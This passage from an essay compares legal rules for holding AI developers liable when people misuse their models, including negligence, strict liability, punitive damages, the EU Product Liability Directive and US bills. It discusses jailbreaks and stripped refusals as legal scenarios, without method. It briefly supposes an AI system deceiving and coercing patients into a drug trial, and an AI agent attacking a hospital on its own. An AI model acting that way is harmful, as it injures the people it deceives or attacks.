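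In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that governments should reward such benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes and leave liability to deal with the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision. If the government gave the developer £10m a year for being useful, the developer would still save £2m by refusing the questions. The government would have to pay for those particular answers and for countless others, which no public body could realistically manage.

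Ramakrishnan's answer is convincing for ordinary abilities such as programming and email. It is much weaker against liability for a known jailbreak, because hardly anyone benefits when a poisoner gets round a refusal. Honest users lose something if the fix makes the model refuse reasonable questions, but a developer can often reduce that loss by blocking only the most dangerous answers. With open weights, the benefits are much harder to separate from the risk, because the developer may have to withhold the weights from everyone to keep them from one criminal.

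Strict liability would therefore change the result most in the open-weight case, where it could also do the most damage to useful work. In the hosted case, it would mainly relieve the colleague of having to prove carelessness, which she might be able to do anyway.

### A narrower strict rule

A legislature could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen. Courts would struggle to create this rule. American judges generally apply strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, which is why gun shops are not subject to it. They are also reluctant to call an activity abnormally dangerous once it is common, and powerful models are quickly becoming common.

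Ramakrishnan's main objection is that somebody would have to decide which models count as dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid by itself surely does. The answer is less obvious for a model that finds weaknesses in sophisticated software, or one that finds them only in simple software. Ramakrishnan argues that the sensible way to decide is to weigh the risk of each ability against the reasons for releasing it, which negligence courts already do. Publishing a model that finds security flaws might prevent more attacks than it enables, if defenders use it to repair their systems first.

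That is a good reason to keep the list of dangerous abilities short. Legislatures regularly use rough definitions to regulate explosives and poisons, so a statute could still name a few abilities, such as substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and leave hacking to negligence law.

Even a short list would not deal with the developer that can't pay damages. Ramakrishnan imagines a company with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in either of two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but one disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion, and the more dangerous release is more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a court might find that the company took reasonable care by choosing the safer release, and the company would then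 owe nothing.

He also thinks strict liability could make open release more attractive to a company that wants to avoid claims, because misuse of open weights is harder for victims to trace. A court applying negligence can at least find such a release careless. Strict liability disregards the developer's carelessness, so the lack of evidence would help the developer.

Ramakrishnan accepts that proving carelessness can be unfairly hard when a model goes badly wrong by itself. He would let American juries infer carelessness if a model's behaviour closely resembled a serious crime or plainly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect. A judge could also require the developer to prove it had been careful. The colleague might use such a rule if the public could expect the model to refuse her poisoner's request. The neighbour probably couldn't, because a model without refusals is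 working as the stranger intended when it answers a poisoner.

### Punitive damages for disasters that have not happened

To address the problem of bankruptcy, Weil proposes in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that companies should pay earlier. A court dealing with a smaller injury would add punitive damages for the risk of a catastrophe too large for anyone to compensate. In his example, an AI system deceives and coerces patients into joining a drug trial, and some of them fall ill and sue. Their injuries can be compensated, but they are also evidence that the company released a system that might have done something far worse.

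He calculates the punitive damages for each claimant, *S*, as follows:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ ÷ *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ ÷ *E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, judged by what the company knew or should have known when it trained or released the system. *C*ₚ is the claimant's own compensation, and *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm expected from the company's conduct. *E*ₚ measures how far the precautions that would have reduced the claimant's injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. *E*ₐ is the average of that measure across all compensable injuries.

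Suppose a release created a 0.01% chance of a £10 trillion catastrophe, so *N* is £1bn, and the total compensable harm is £100m. The poisoned colleague's compensation is £2m, or 2% of that total. She would receive an extra £20m if the precautions relevant to her case were of average value against catastrophe, or £10m if they were half as valuable.

The formula suits misuse quite well. The extra damages would be large for a jailbreak that reveals how to make poison, because closing it might also stop someone from making a weapon, and small for one that produces insulting messages, because closing it would do little to prevent a catastrophe. A developer could reduce the damages it owes by making catastrophe less likely, even if ordinary claims did not fall. That would reward research into tamper-resistant models far more than negligence does.

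A court would need a believable figure for *N*, which would be hard to produce. English judges already have good reason to distrust a claimed difference between a 0.3% and a 0.5% chance of disaster, and an estimate of *N* could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Weil suggests that safety evaluators could estimate how likely particular routes to catastrophe are, but he acknowledges that more work is needed.

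The formula would also need legislation to work in England, where courts rarely award punitive damages. In the United States, the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the colleague's £20m is exactly ten times her compensation.

In *The Limits of Liability*, Weil (2024) concedes that liability works poorly for catastrophes that come without warning, because a court has no earlier claim to attach punitive damages to. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he would add compulsory insurance and put part of any punitive damages into a fund for AI safety. The fund could pay for research whose benefits a single company can't keep to itself.

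### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will apply a form of strict liability to software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. No court has yet applied the Directive to the misuse of a model, so what follows is partly prediction.

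The Directive expressly defines software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. This answers for Europe a question that American judges are still arguing about in the ChatGPT cases. But the Directive excludes information, and a developer might describe a poison recipe as information. Under the older rules, the EU's highest court rejected a claim against an Austrian newspaper whose health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The colleague would have to argue that the defect was in the software's safeguards and not in the words it produced.

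Under the Directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which can include some misuse. The Directive's example is a machine operator who loses concentration. Poisoning a colleague is very different, so a developer would argue that nobody is entitled to expect software to be safe when a murderer uses it.

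The colleague has a better argument based on security. Under the Directive, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The Directive gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity weakness, and a known jailbreak is a similar weakness. But she must first persuade the court that the jailbreak made the model defective, and a developer would reply that every model can be jailbroken with enough effort.

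The timing rules favour her. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect results from software within its control, including a failure to provide an update needed for safety. The developer of a hosted model keeps that control, so it could not rely on the jailbreak having been unknown at release. It might still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control, but that defence would have no realistic chance two weeks after a clear report of the jailbreak.

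The Directive also makes proof easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may only need to show that it is likely.

The open-weight case is much harder. The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who shares a small model should escape liability. A company that gives its weights away to attract business may not, and a licence that forbids certain uses could prevent the company's model from counting as open-source software.

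A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and supplies it to others becomes a manufacturer too. Someone who removes a model's refusals and distributes the modified copy commercially could therefore be liable to its victims. However, where product safety law sets no test of its own, a change to a product's performance or purpose counts as substantial only if the original manufacturer did not foresee it in its risk assessment. A developer that candidly predicted that someone would remove its model's refusals might find it harder to shift responsibility to the person who did so, which adds to the knowledge problem.

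The neighbour would still have to show that the developer's original model was defective. If no developer can make a model's refusals permanent, people are hardly entitled to expect permanent refusals.

The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not compensate a pensioner for savings lost to a fraudster, so it would help fraud victims little more than English negligence law does. In practice, its strongest incentives are for developers to keep updating hosted models and to document what they did.

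The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made carelessness and causation easier to prove in other claims about AI. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left and the case for a new law with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

American product liability also has gaps. Ramakrishnan points out that it applies only to products sold or distributed commercially. It would not cover a model stolen from a developer's servers, and almost certainly not one published without a commercial motive. If courts extended it to models released for free, a hobbyist who built an app on one might also be liable, since everyone who distributes a defective product can be liable for it.

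### The Consumer Protection Act and the Law Commission's review

Britain left the EU before the new Directive existed, and its own statute is much narrower. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but defines a product as goods or electricity. Freshfields reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that the Act will apply to AI mainly when it forms part of a physical product. A faulty model could therefore lead to strict liability if it were built into a surgical robot, but probably not if it were offered on a website. Where the Act does not apply and nobody is at fault, the Taskforce says "the risk of harm lies where it falls", meaning that the injured person bears the loss.

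Even if the Act covered hosted models, its timing rules would suit them badly. Under the Act, safety depends largely on what people could expect when the producer supplied the product, and the producer has a defence if the defect did not exist then. Those rules make more sense for a kettle, which the manufacturer never touches again, than for a model that its developer runs and changes every week. The colleague could argue that each answer is a new supply, but the Act was not written with that in mind.

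So neither poisoning victim is likely to succeed under the 1987 Act. The Law Commission, which advises Parliament on reforming the law of England and Wales, is reviewing the product liability regime, including how it should apply to AI and other software. Freshfields said the review was still under way in July 2026, so no change is imminent.

If Parliament copied the Directive, the colleague would benefit more than the neighbour. Parliament could improve on the Directive by saying whether a known jailbreak can be a defect, and whether a company that publishes weights for commercial reasons counts as a producer. Until Parliament changes the law, a British developer could face a strict liability claim from a victim in Paris but only a negligence claim from one in London.

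### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from certain claims if it meets agreed conditions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes one for claims over misuse. Governments would authorise private bodies to inspect AI developers that volunteered. A developer that met a heightened standard of care would receive a certificate, and people harmed by its users could not sue it for the misuse.

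Ball would let several of these certifying bodies compete, so that they could try different standards and methods. They might check how well a company's models resist jailbreaks and how the company monitors them. They could also pass safety information between companies that worry that sharing it directly would break competition law. Negligence law gives companies little incentive to share such information. Certifying bodies would help because a company could report a new jailbreak to them without revealing it to claimants and criminals.

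The colleague would lose her claim if the developer had a valid certificate. It is less clear whether the neighbour would lose his, because the stranger who stripped the safeguards from the open-weight model was never the developer's customer. Ball accepts that developers can't guarantee some of these safeguards once people have the weights, and says it is unclear how to resolve this.

A safe harbour reduces harm only if the certificate requires at least as much care as the threat of liability would. In the earlier example, a developer that was sure to be held liable if it was careless spent £20m a year on safeguards. That left £20m a year of expected harm, but the developer owed no damages because it had taken reasonable care. Suppose it can now get a certificate by spending £5m a year on paperwork and minor tests that cut the chance of a £2bn harm only from 3% to 2.9%. It will take the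 certificate and spend £15m a year less than before. Expected harm will rise to £58m a year, and the victims will be able to sue only the criminal.

Competition between certifying bodies makes this danger worse, because developers can choose the one with the weakest requirements. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate investments the banks were selling. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and government oversight might work, but officials would have to recognise a weak standard before a disaster exposed it.

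A demanding certificate, by contrast, could cost a developer more than it saves. If only 30% of claims against a careless developer succeed, the developer expects to pay £18m a year in damages, and it would not spend £20m on safeguards to avoid that. Most misuse claims pose little threat to developers under English law, so protection from liability gives them little incentive to seek a certificate. A safe harbour would therefore work better alongside strict liability than alongside the present English rules.

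In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball also suggested that AI systems could negotiate contracts dividing the risk between developers and their customers. Developers that took part would be protected from negligence claims. One reader objected that the central question concerned a careless developer and an injured stranger with no contract between them. Ball's contracts could include compensation for strangers, but neither the colleague nor the neighbour would take part in negotiating the amount.

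A more modest safe harbour would treat a certificate as evidence of reasonable care that a claimant could rebut. The developer would still have to answer for a jailbreak that it learned about after the inspection and ignored. English law already treats official guidance and industry practice in a similar way.

### Statutory duties and the vetoed California bill

A legislature can also say directly what developers must do. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100m to train. Choi quotes its central duty, which was to take "reasonable care to avoid producing a covered model or covered model derivative" that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties and cyberattacks causing at least $500m in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

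The words "materially enabling" and "derivative" would have mattered most for misuse. "Materially enabling" covered developers whose models helped somebody else to do the harm. "Derivative" meant that a developer kept the duty even if a stranger fine-tuned its model, unless the fine-tuning used more than $10m of computing power. In that case the result counted as a new model, and the responsibility passed to whoever had fine-tuned it. Stripping a model's refusals usually costs far less than $10m, so the original developer would have remained responsible for most stripped copies.

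The bill would not have helped either poisoning victim, because a single poisoning is not a mass-casualty event. California's attorney general would have enforced it, and it would mainly have affected what developers did before release, when precautions matter most for open weights. But it left "reasonable care" as uncertain as it is in negligence law, and a developer could still have argued that nobody knew how to make refusals permanent.

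Later laws require less of developers. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to disclose their precautions against catastrophic misuse, but neither gives victims a right to sue when a developer breaks it.

Breach of a more specific duty could help a claimant more in court. Choi explains that American courts sometimes treat a breach of a safety statute, such as a traffic law, as proof of carelessness. English courts first ask whether Parliament meant the duty to give injured people a claim. A statute requiring developers to close serious jailbreaks within, say, seven days of a verified report could settle that question expressly. It would give the colleague a simple case, but a fixed deadline might encourage rushed fixes and would not help the neighbour.

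### Bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, several American proposals would go further, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

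The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft backed by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when AI agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

A rule on liability for a model's unintended actions, like the one in the SAFE AI Act draft, might not cover misuse. If an AI agent attacks a hospital on its own, nobody intended the attack, and such a rule could make the developer pay. But if a jailbroken model writes ransomware at a criminal's request, it has done what its user intended. A claimant could argue that the developer never intended it, though the rule would probably need clearer wording to cover her. Both poisoning victims would face the same problem.

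The other two bills concentrate on regulation. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. A licensing system like the MONITOR Act's could do more about open weights than any rule on damages, because the government could refuse permission before anybody downloaded them. But it would not compensate the neighbour if the regulator approved a model that a stranger then misused, and it could not stop people downloading models published abroad.

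The table compares the rules on the two poisonings. In every row, the poisoner himself is liable if the victim can find him.

| Rule | Known jailbreak of a hosted model | Stripped open-weight model | Work it rewards most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer pays if it owed a duty and its careless delay made the difference | The developer rarely pays, unless the release was careless | Prompt fixes |
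| Strict liability that expressly covers misuse | The developer pays if its model made the difference | The same, if the victim can identify the model | Any precaution that saves more than it costs, including research or withholding the weights |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The developer pays if the jailbreak was a defect that caused the injury | The developer probably doesn't pay; a business that supplied the altered copy might | Safety updates and good records |
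| Consumer Protection Act 1987 | The developer probably doesn't pay, because the model isn't goods | The same | Safety of AI inside physical products |
| Ball's safe harbour | A certified developer doesn't pay | Unclear | Whatever the certificate requires |
| A duty like the one in SB 1047 | The state could penalise the developer, but not over a single poisoning | The same, even after cheap fine-tuning | Testing before release |
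| Liability for unintended actions | The developer probably doesn't pay, because the user intended the harm | The same | Preventing models from causing harm by themselves |
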